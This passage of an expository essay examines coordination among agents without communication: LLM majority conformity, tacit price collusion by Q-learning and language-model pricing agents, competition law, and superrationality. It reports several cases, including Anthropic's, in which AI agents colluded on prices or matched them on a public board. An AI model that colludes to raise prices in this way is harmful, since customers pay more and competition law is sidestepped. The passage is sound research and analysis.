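where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and in effect tosses a coin. If β is 1, an agent facing a 30–20 split joins the majority with probability 60%, which is exactly the majority's present share, so the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the lead grows quickly.

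A growing lead isn't enough for unanimity, because agents occasionally choose the other option even when everyone else agrees. With m = 1, the probability of this is about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will have fewer than about one dissenter at a time only if β is above half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew, which limits the size of group that can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. They measured how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree in only one run,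 but the chance of 1,000 agents reaching unanimity by tossing coins is 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹.

The reason the force weakens in larger groups is less clear. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) finds that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length, but have more trouble recognising a weak one as the list gets longer. On that account, the limit is perceptual, and stating the totals in the prompt might raise it. However, De Marzo and colleagues saw no major change in how well the models counted when they varied the length of the list, so they link the effect to the social framing of the prompt.

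The experiment is easy to over-interpret. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The agents didn't have to divide work or share private knowledge. They only needed to know what the others had chosen, so seeing those choices helped.

The same habit does harm when one option is right. An agent that copies a choice learns about the world only if whoever made the choice had information about it. Dolan describes a follow-up study in which models judged simple pictures, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. They were always correct alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. In another study, groups of 50 agents settled on positions that their members tended to reject individually. A few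 agents programmed never to change their minds could shift a whole group to a new position, which the group kept after the experimenters removed those agents.

### Testing whether information passes

The agents in several of these experiments are described as working without communication, yet they clearly influenced one another. A test that doesn't depend on what people call a message would help. One possibility is to ask whether an agent's behaviour would change if another agent's actions were replaced.

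The test compares two runs of the system with the same starting state, prior agreements, programs and random draws. In the second run, agent 1's actions are overridden from the moment the agents separate. If agent 2 ever chooses differently, information has passed from agent 1 to agent 2. The test must also be repeated with the agents' roles swapped, because information may flow only one way.

| Situation | Action to replace | Does the other agent choose differently? |
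|---|---|---|
| Two robots map separate branches | Robot 1's route | No |
| Two robots choose a meeting place by the weather | Robot 1's destination | No |
| Two copies of a program turn left at every fork | One copy's turn | No |
| Robot 2 waits for robot 1 at the shaft | Robot 1's return | Yes |
| Bob cooks while Alice, who has a phone, shops | Alice's silence | Yes |
| Two robots graze one field | Robot 1's path | Yes |
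| The sump | Robot 1's pumping | Yes |
| The sump | Robot 2's pumping | No, because robot 1 has already acted |

The test distinguishes influence from correlation. The two copies of a program are only correlated, but firms that set their prices after seeing a rival's are exchanging information, even if they never speak.

Control theorists make a similar distinction. In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) calls a team static if no member's decisions affect the information that another receives, and dynamic otherwise. This definition depends on what agents could learn, whereas the replacement test depends on what they use. If a robot can see its partner's tracks but ignores them, the team is dynamic, yet replacing the partner's path wouldn't change what the robot does.

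Both runs have to use the same random draws. In the earlier version of the CHSH game with a shared coin and a secret message, comparing averages reveals no communication. But if we keep the coin toss the same and change robot 1's message from "flooded" to "dry", robot 2 switches exits whenever its own branch is flooded. Entangled particles are a harder case because there is no predetermined list of results to hold fixed. We can compare only averages, and these don't change.

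We also have to compare choices rather than results. If robot 1 draws more power from a shared generator, robot 2's pump may slow down. That changes how much water is pumped, but it gives robot 2 no information unless robot 2 notices the change and responds.

The test can be made quantitative. De Marzo and colleagues' β measures how strongly an agent's choice depends on the choices it sees, and a β of 0 would mean that no information passes. In Group Binary Search, a similar measure is the share of an error that a group corrects. Neither number measures whether the information helps. The models in that game reacted more strongly than people did to what the group had done, but most took longer to reach the target.

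It is much easier to prove that information passes than that it doesn't. A single replacement that changes agent 2's behaviour proves that it does, but to rule it out we would have to try every replacement, including rare ones. If the robots have agreed that a plank across a tunnel means "searched", we would miss this signal even after trying a hundred replacements in which robot 1 takes different routes but never touches a plank.

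## Cooperation that each agent is tempted to abandon

Robots that share a goal gain nothing by exploiting what they see each other do. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can also see each other's prices, but each would like to take the other's customers. Suppose each can charge a high or low price. The table lists their daily profits in hundreds of euros, with station 1's first.

| | Station 2 charges high | Station 2 charges low |
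|---|---|---|
| **Station 1 charges high** | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| **Station 1 charges low** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

If station 2 charges the high price, station 1 earns 9 by charging the low price and only 5 by matching. If station 2 charges the low price, station 1 earns 1 by matching and nothing otherwise. So the low price is better for station 1 either way, and the same is true for station 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both charge the low price and earn 1 each, although they would earn 5 each if both charged the high price. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both do better if neither confesses than if both do.

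Messages don't remove the problem, because the stations could promise each other to charge the high price and each would still earn more by breaking the promise. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in incentives, unless the agents' choices are correlated because they run the same program. Repeating the game can change the incentives without any messages. When the agents are firms, though, they gain at their customers' expense.

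### How repetition sustains a high price

The stations set prices every day, so each can make tomorrow's price depend on what the other charges today. Suppose both charge the high price until one cuts it, and then both charge the low price forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. A station that keeps the high price earns 5 a day, while one that cuts it earns 9 today and 1 on every later day.

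The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one euro of profit tomorrow. It is below 1 if a firm prefers earlier profits or thinks the rivalry may end. Earning 5 every day is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ), so neither station gains by cutting its price if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, holding the price is worth 50 and cutting it is worth 18. The threat is credible because neither station can gain by charging the high price once both expect the low one.

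Now suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost and share a monopoly profit M equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of M once, and competition then reduces everyone's profit to zero. The high price is an equilibrium if

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold rises with the number of firms because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

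The firms also have to notice the cut. If the others take k periods to respond, the firm that cut its price collects M in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ if rivals respond after one period | Lowest δ if rivals respond after four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.97 |

If the rivals never find out, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter cheating. A firm that sees only its own sales can't tell a rival's secret price cut from a slow week. It will start unprovoked price wars if it retaliates after every slow week, but its rivals can cheat freely if it never does.

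Impatience alone rarely stops firms from cooperating if they change prices often. Suppose each firm values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today. If firms can change prices only once a year, at most ten of them can sustain the high price. If they can change prices every day, in theory more than 3,000 can. In practice, far fewer firms would already have trouble monitoring one another and settling on one price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that pricing software can help with the monitoring, because it detects a price cut and responds quickly.

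The arrangement fails if both stations know which day will be the last. If they know that they will close after day 100, neither has anything to lose by cutting its price on day 100. Since both will cut then, neither has a reason to hold the price on day 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Punishment doesn't have to last forever, which matters when firms make mistakes. In the petrol station example, a station that cuts its price gains 4 today and loses 4 on each later day of low prices. A two-day price war is enough to deter the cut if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62.

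Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep doing something jointly profitable, such as charging high prices, without any agreement. The theory shows that this can be an equilibrium, but so is competing every day, and so are many prices in between. Firms that can't talk therefore also face the matching problem of choosing the same equilibrium, and the theory does not predict whether they will solve it.

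### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude without being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two programs selling similar products set prices at the same time, each choosing from 15 options. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, but did so less often as they learned. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

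Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a monopoly. Pairs of programs averaged 85%, groups of three averaged 64% and groups of four averaged 56%. According to a survey they cite, people in similar experiments often collude in pairs, but rarely in groups of three and almost never in larger groups. They also note that some later experiments found more collusion.

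Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to compete. At δ = 0.35, where the programs value future profits too little for punishment to deter a price cut, the profit measure fell to 16%, and rounding prices to the 15 options could account for most of that. Programs that couldn't remember past prices also had little success keeping prices high.

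Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Doubts about speed and punishment

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 97 years if a period is an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

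Newer algorithms can learn to collude faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a method that uses neural networks, so that each observation also improves the program's estimates for nearby prices. It can reach a collusive outcome in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices are set hourly. Learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the rest, the gain from cutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

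However, a one-period cut may be the wrong test. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market. As before, the pairs learned to charge high prices, and a forced one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. But a program would have earned 17.5% more on average by switching to the best possible response to its partner's fixed strategy. The high prices lasted because neither program had learned how to exploit the other.

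The apparent punishment also followed price increases. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to *raise* its price, its partner cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as before. Most pairs returned to the same prices or price cycle from any starting point, so the recovery is little evidence of the price cut's purpose. These results don't rule out deterrence by themselves, because a strategy can in principle punish every departure from an agreed price, including an increase. The profitable deviations are stronger evidence against deterrence.

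That evidence conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' calculations, in which the programs were on average only 0.2% short of their best response. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ended training after two million steps and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 steps, whereas Calvano and colleagues let each session run until the strategies stopped changing.

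Both teams found that coordination depends mostly on the programs having trained together. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, though the programs recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, the gap between the programs' prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%. A firm therefore can't train such a program in private and expect it to collude immediately with another firm's program.

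Learning algorithms other than Q-learning often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven such algorithms in every possible pairing. The algorithms sold identical products, and the cheaper seller took the whole market. After ten million periods, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings.

### Petrol stations in Germany

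German petrol stations must publish their prices, which helps drivers compare them but also lets pricing software monitor every rival. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the team, describe four measures: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to the weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly from the summer of 2017.

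Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since headquarters may help pay for it. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. There was no such increase at stations with no local competitor, which would also have benefited if the software had merely been better at predicting demand.

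In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. After such adoption, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The theory of tacit collusion predicts this pattern. The exact sizes of the increases are less certain. In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 9% overall and by 28% in two-station markets where both adopted.

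The data can't show whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, one supplier's program may have set the prices at competing stations. The similarity would then have a common cause, and the stations' programs would not have needed to learn to collude. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies this possibility in Australia's electricity market, where competing owners of large batteries delegate their bids to the same few software providers. According to the paper, direct evidence on algorithms and collusion is still scarce.

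### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was an AI.

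In this market, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods when the instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, when the instructions instead repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. A firm could easily choose the second wording without intending to collude.

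In February 2026 the team repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, though no longer among the strongest. The average price was 1.79, and the agents captured 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written concerns about price wars affected their prices. They rewound the original runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning to avoid a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes recommending undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced the prices and were not just explanations added afterwards.

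The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, when a competitor's price was ten cents lower, an agent's price in the next period was about one cent lower on average. Even if the competitor kept its price down, the estimates imply that the agent would lower its own by only about two cents in total. When agents with different instructions played each other, the one that charged less earned more. The agents seem to have avoided cutting prices more because they expected price wars than because their rivals would have started them. A large cut might have provoked a stronger response than these averages suggest.

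In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions that should matter according to the theory, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and others to care mostly about immediate profit.

| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
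| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

Most of these results fit the theory. Collusion weakened when one agent was impatient or knew less about its rival's past prices, and it almost disappeared with five agents. The increase with three agents doesn't fit, but it may partly reflect the baseline. Keppo and colleagues measured the increase against the competitive price, which an extra seller usually lowers.

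How a firm sets up its agent also matters. Bichler and colleagues found that language models that chose a price every period from the raw price history could keep prices high, even when the products were identical. Models that periodically chose a range of prices and a probability for each, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards competition. The set-ups differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

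### Three to eight agents and a listings board

Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents included a pricing game that compared agents with and without a private channel. Between three and eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

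Anthropic then removed all direct channels between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. The listings let the agents communicate implicitly, because each price affected sales and also showed the others what its seller was doing.

Anthropic describes this as collusion, but equal prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with the same costs and similar goods would also charge the same price if they competed until nobody made a profit. To distinguish collusion from competition, we need to know how far prices were above cost and what happened when one agent undercut the rest. The experiment does show that removing the private channel did not stop the agents from coordinating their prices.

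A communication channel doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic found that agents who could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If they knew which round was the last, the argument about the petrol stations' final day would explain why they stopped cooperating, and their similarity would explain why they all stopped together.

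### Parallel prices and agreements

Most competition law would treat the two versions of Anthropic's game differently if the sellers were real firms. It prohibits rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but not from charging the same high price. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Two petrol stations have usually acted lawfully if one raises its price and the other sees this and follows, but they have broken the law if their managers arranged the same increase by phone.

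The legal line therefore depends on whether the rivals reached an understanding, not on whether information passed between them. Changing one station's price would change the other's in either case. Courts and regulators look for signs of an understanding, such as an exchange of promises. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm adopting pricing software on its own would not break most jurisdictions' competition statutes, even if the software learned to collude tacitly.

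There are good reasons for this line. High prices can result from high costs or strong demand, so it is hard to prove that collusion caused them. It is also hard to say what a court should order a firm to do instead. A station can't set its prices sensibly while ignoring the one across the road, and a ban on responding to rivals would also stop it from matching their price cuts. Under a ban on agreements, managers at least know what to avoid.

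The case against treating tacit collusion more leniently than explicit agreement is that customers pay the same high price either way. Calvano and colleagues note that the law has been lenient partly because tacit collusion is very difficult for people. If it is easier for software, the same leniency will allow more harm. Investigators can also demand a copy of a pricing program and test how it responds to price cuts, which they could never do with a human manager.

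This has led some economists to propose banning particular pricing rules as well as agreements. Regulators could test programs before firms use them and reject those that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high. But such a test could mislead, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs appeared to punish a one-period price cut even though a better-planned deviation would usually have been profitable. A ban on retaliation might also miss GPT-4 agents like those Fish and colleagues studied, which kept prices high while barely retaliating. Testing the prices themselves would avoid both problems, but it would again be hard to prove what caused those prices.

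Recent rules have mostly dealt with software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another firm into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, also focused on shared information. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop using competitors' current private data in its recommendations.

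However, competitors don't automatically break the law by using the same pricing software. Clark and Ershov describe a January 2023 lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that did so. A federal court dismissed it in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025, finding that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not in themselves restrain competition.

These rules largely do not cover separate programs that watch public prices, such as the agents in most of the experiments. The European Commission is still gathering evidence, and *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) lists the Commission's 2025 call for tenders on "Modern pricing and risks of collusion". American officials have concentrated on what firms should know about their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who told companies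 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking the model is not much of a safeguard, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude, although agents running GPT-4 had kept prices above the competitive level in their experiments.

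## Cooperation between agents with no causal link

Agents that choose once and never see one another's choices can't respond to cheating. Some philosophers argue that such agents should still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they reason alike, because each agent's choice is evidence of what the others choose.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes testing cooperation without communication on 20 friends. He asked each for a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, and matched every answer against each of the other 19. Two Cs earned $3 each and two Ds earned $1 each. When the letters differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. He told the friends not to consult one another and to aim only to earn as much money as possible for themselves.

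Each of the 20 would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Instead, 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

Hofstadter thought all 20 players should have cooperated. Two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without any contact, because the arithmetic is the same for both. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles the dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer. Then either all 20 will cooperate or all 20 will defect, and they earn more if they all cooperate. Hofstadter called thinkers superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

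Hofstadter's experiment was a poor test of the idea. One cooperator had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to print that he had defected. Hofstadter also wished he had stressed in the letter that all the players were highly rational.

### Evidence and causes

Suppose two players face these payoffs once, and each thinks the other will make the same choice with probability p. Under evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken that action. The expected payoff is therefore 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p for defecting. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, about 71%. At p = 0.9, a cooperator expects 2.70 and a defector 1.40.

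Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Neither player can affect the other's choice, so the calculation uses a fixed probability, q, that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is at least 1, so a causal reasoner defects at every value of p, even against an exact copy. The earlier replacement test would also show no influence here.

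The evidential threshold can be far lower than 5/7. In Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other doesn't take the $1,000. If cooperating costs c and the other's cooperation is worth b, an evidential reasoner cooperates when p, the probability that both make the same choice, exceeds (1 + c/b)/2. For Lewis's prisoners, that threshold is 50.05%. Two people who are only slightly alike could meet it, so the dispute isn't confined to copies.

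Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a person receives a closed box and can also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000. One way to predict the choice is to watch a replica of the person make it, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica. Lewis concluded that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem.

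### The case for each choice

Lewis would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are that they will choose alike. What a prisoner does now doesn't affect whether he gets the million, so taking the money makes him $1,000 richer. A friend who had seen the other prisoner's choice would advise him to take it, whatever that choice was. Cooperating would give him evidence that the other prisoner cooperates too, but wouldn't make the other prisoner any more likely to do so. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) recounts Lewis's later charge that evidential reasoners are "managing the news".

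The case for cooperating is strongest for exact copies in identical surroundings whose decisions involve no chance. They can't choose differently from each other, so two of the four cells in the payoff table are impossible, and the choice is between payoffs of 3 and 1. The friend's advice wrongly assumes that a player could switch to D while the copy stayed at C. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who does whatever he does. To have a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it isn't real causation, but is just as good for getting things done.

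Isaacs and Levinstein also defend the evidential calculation for less perfect cases. Someone working out what they would get from cooperating needs to consider only the possible worlds in which they cooperate. The chance that the other player cooperates in those worlds is the probability that evidential reasoners use.

Evidential reasoners earn more than causal reasoners when each plays against a copy of itself. Causal reasoners can accept this but reply that the evidential reasoners were lucky in their partners, and that each could still have earned $2 more by defecting. The two sides disagree about what a player should hold fixed when imagining a different choice, and comparing their payoffs can't resolve this disagreement. In a survey of philosophers published in 2014, about 30% would take both the $1,000 and the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and about 20% only the closed box.

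Both sides agree that a causal reasoner should commit to cooperating if it learns today that someone will copy it tonight and that the copies will play tomorrow, because committing now will cause every copy to cooperate. This commitment is a prior agreement that the agent makes with itself. It doesn't help with a partner who already exists and is similar for some other reason.

### From copies to distant strangers

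Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies superrationality to agents so far away that no signal can pass between us and them. He thinks superrationality matters much less on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide.

Oesterheld's story of a devious postal worker shows why such evidence matters. Twenty similar players can each either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's winnings, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. They get $38 each if all cooperate and $5 each if all defect. As one player mails in a choice to cooperate, the postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, says that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives the player almost no evidence about what the others will do, so the player switches to defecting. If every player hears a similar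 forecast, nearly all of them defect. Each player would want to hear the forecast, but they end up about $33 each worse off than if all had cooperated. Oesterheld argues that they should commit in advance to ignore it. Distant agents don't need to make this commitment, because nobody can give them such a forecast.

His argument has four premises.

- The universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason about such choices much as we do, and some of them have different values.
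- If one of these agents cooperates, that is evidence that others do too.
- Agents should act on this evidence, even though their choices have no effect on one another.
- Agents can estimate one another's values well enough to benefit them.

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering by 1 more unit or create 100 units of what distant agents value, such as art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover has run out of interesting things to make but could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If each helps the other's cause, both causes do better. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

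Oesterheld gives a calculation for n agents with unrelated values whose choices always match. Each can produce b units for its own values or g units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them help others, each agent can expect n × (k/n) × g = k × g units for its own values. Cooperating is better whenever k × g is greater than b. An agent that could produce 10 units for itself or 4 for each of three others should help the others, because 12 is more than 10.

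An agent can gain by helping agents that can't help it, because its choice is evidence that others that can help it are doing the same. No agent has to repay a particular benefactor. The number of agents cancels out of the calculation, and an agent gives its own values no special priority.

### Which goals could gain

Agents gain most from cooperating if they care about outcomes everywhere and value the total across all places. Someone who wants less total suffering benefits from every reduction, however far away, and doesn't need to know what anyone else is doing. But the agents must want different things to gain from cooperating. If they all want less suffering, their goal is separable, and each already does its part by reducing suffering nearby.

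Agents who care only about their own surroundings have nothing to gain from cooperating with agents they have no causal link to, because those agents cannot make them richer or their neighbours safer. Someone who cares only about keeping rules themselves, such as never lying, also has nothing to gain, though they could gain if they also wanted fewer lies told anywhere. Most people seem to fall in between, since they care somewhat about strangers but do much less for those far away.

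Some values cover the whole universe but don't add up across places. An agent might want at least one copy of a certain symphony to exist somewhere. A second copy would add nothing, so distant agents would have to take different roles, which is harder when they reason alike. Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" has the same structure. Any of twenty people can claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims it. The best strategy for superrational players is to each claim with probability 1/20, which produces a winner only 38% of the time.

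Goals that require exact terms of exchange are also difficult. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three similar players can send one another cake but can't communicate. Player 1 values vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 values strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both equally. The table shows the cakes each player gets and what they are worth to that player under Oesterheld's plan (A) and another plan that also benefits everyone (B).

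| | At the start | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla: 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla: 5 | 2 vanilla: 4 |
| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla: 3 | 1 strawberry: 4 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla: 5 |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry: 1 | 2 vanilla: 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla: 2 |

Player 2 gets its strawberry cake from player 3 in plan A and from player 1 in plan B. If players 1 and 2 follow plan A while player 3 follows plan B, player 2 gives away all three of its cakes and gets none back, even though all three players cooperated. Agents who reason similarly may all cooperate but still choose different plans, especially when their positions differ.

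### What ignorance of others' values costs

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the problem as a bargain among a very large number of agents. Each agent knows its own values but can only assign probabilities to the others'. Its own contribution is a negligible part of the total, so its choice matters because of what it implies about everyone else. Choosing to cooperate implies that agents with other values will help it, but also that agents who share its values will divert resources away from those values.

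Suppose there are two sets of values, and each agent can give up 1 unit of value by its own set to produce g units by the other. If half of all agents hold the other values, cooperation benefits the agent's own values when g is above 1. If the agent thinks only a quarter do, then three agents with its values give up a unit for each agent that produces g units in return, so g must be above 3. If it thinks only a tenth do, g must be above 9.

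Agents probably overlap with others in this way, because an agent's own values are some evidence of what similar agents want. Treutlein's formulas show how quickly the gains can shrink. In the table, both sides have equal resources and are equally unsure about each other. "Given" is the share of resources each side spends on the other's values under the bargain, and "gain" is the improvement over no cooperation.

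| Chance that another agent has the other values | Square-root returns: given | Square-root returns: gain | Logarithmic returns: given | Logarithmic returns: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| **25%** | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| **10%** | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root returns, an agent needs four times the resources to achieve twice as much. As the chance of meeting the other values falls, agents give less and also expect less in return, so the gain falls faster than the chance does. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The figures assume a billion units of resources, so even a small share achieves a lot for the other side, and the gains shrink more slowly as the chance falls. The case for cooperating depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody knows for distant agents.

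### Choosing among bargains

Even agents who know one another's values still have to choose the terms of their bargain. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what happens in both places. A unit spent on Alice's values is always worth 1 to her. Spending x units on Bob's values in either place is worth √(2x) to him. In every efficient bargain, Alice and Bob spend the same amount on Bob's values. If they spent different amounts, they could shift some of that spending from one place to the other and help Bob without hurting Alice.

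| | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| **Best bargain for Alice that doesn't harm Bob** | 12.50 | 3.16 |
| **Best bargain for Bob that doesn't harm Alice** | 10.00 | 4.47 |
| **Nash bargain** | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| **Each follows the bargain that suits it best** | 11.25 | 3.82 |

The Nash bargain maximises the product of the two agents' gains. Treutlein suggests it as a focal point because it follows from a few plausible principles that distant agents might also discover. If Alice and Bob each follow their own preferred bargain instead, both still do nearly as well. Unlike the cake traders, they can vary how much they help each other, and neither's help depends on getting exactly the right thing in return.

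Other methods can leave someone worse off than no cooperation. Oesterheld suggests that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the agents' values, with each set of values rescaled to vary by the same amount. Treutlein proves that agents generally have to maximise the same weighted sum to avoid wasting gains. But he gives an example in which rescaling leads player 1 to give up 1 unit so that player 2 gains 3. Player 1 gets nothing in return, so it would refuse if it could foresee this.

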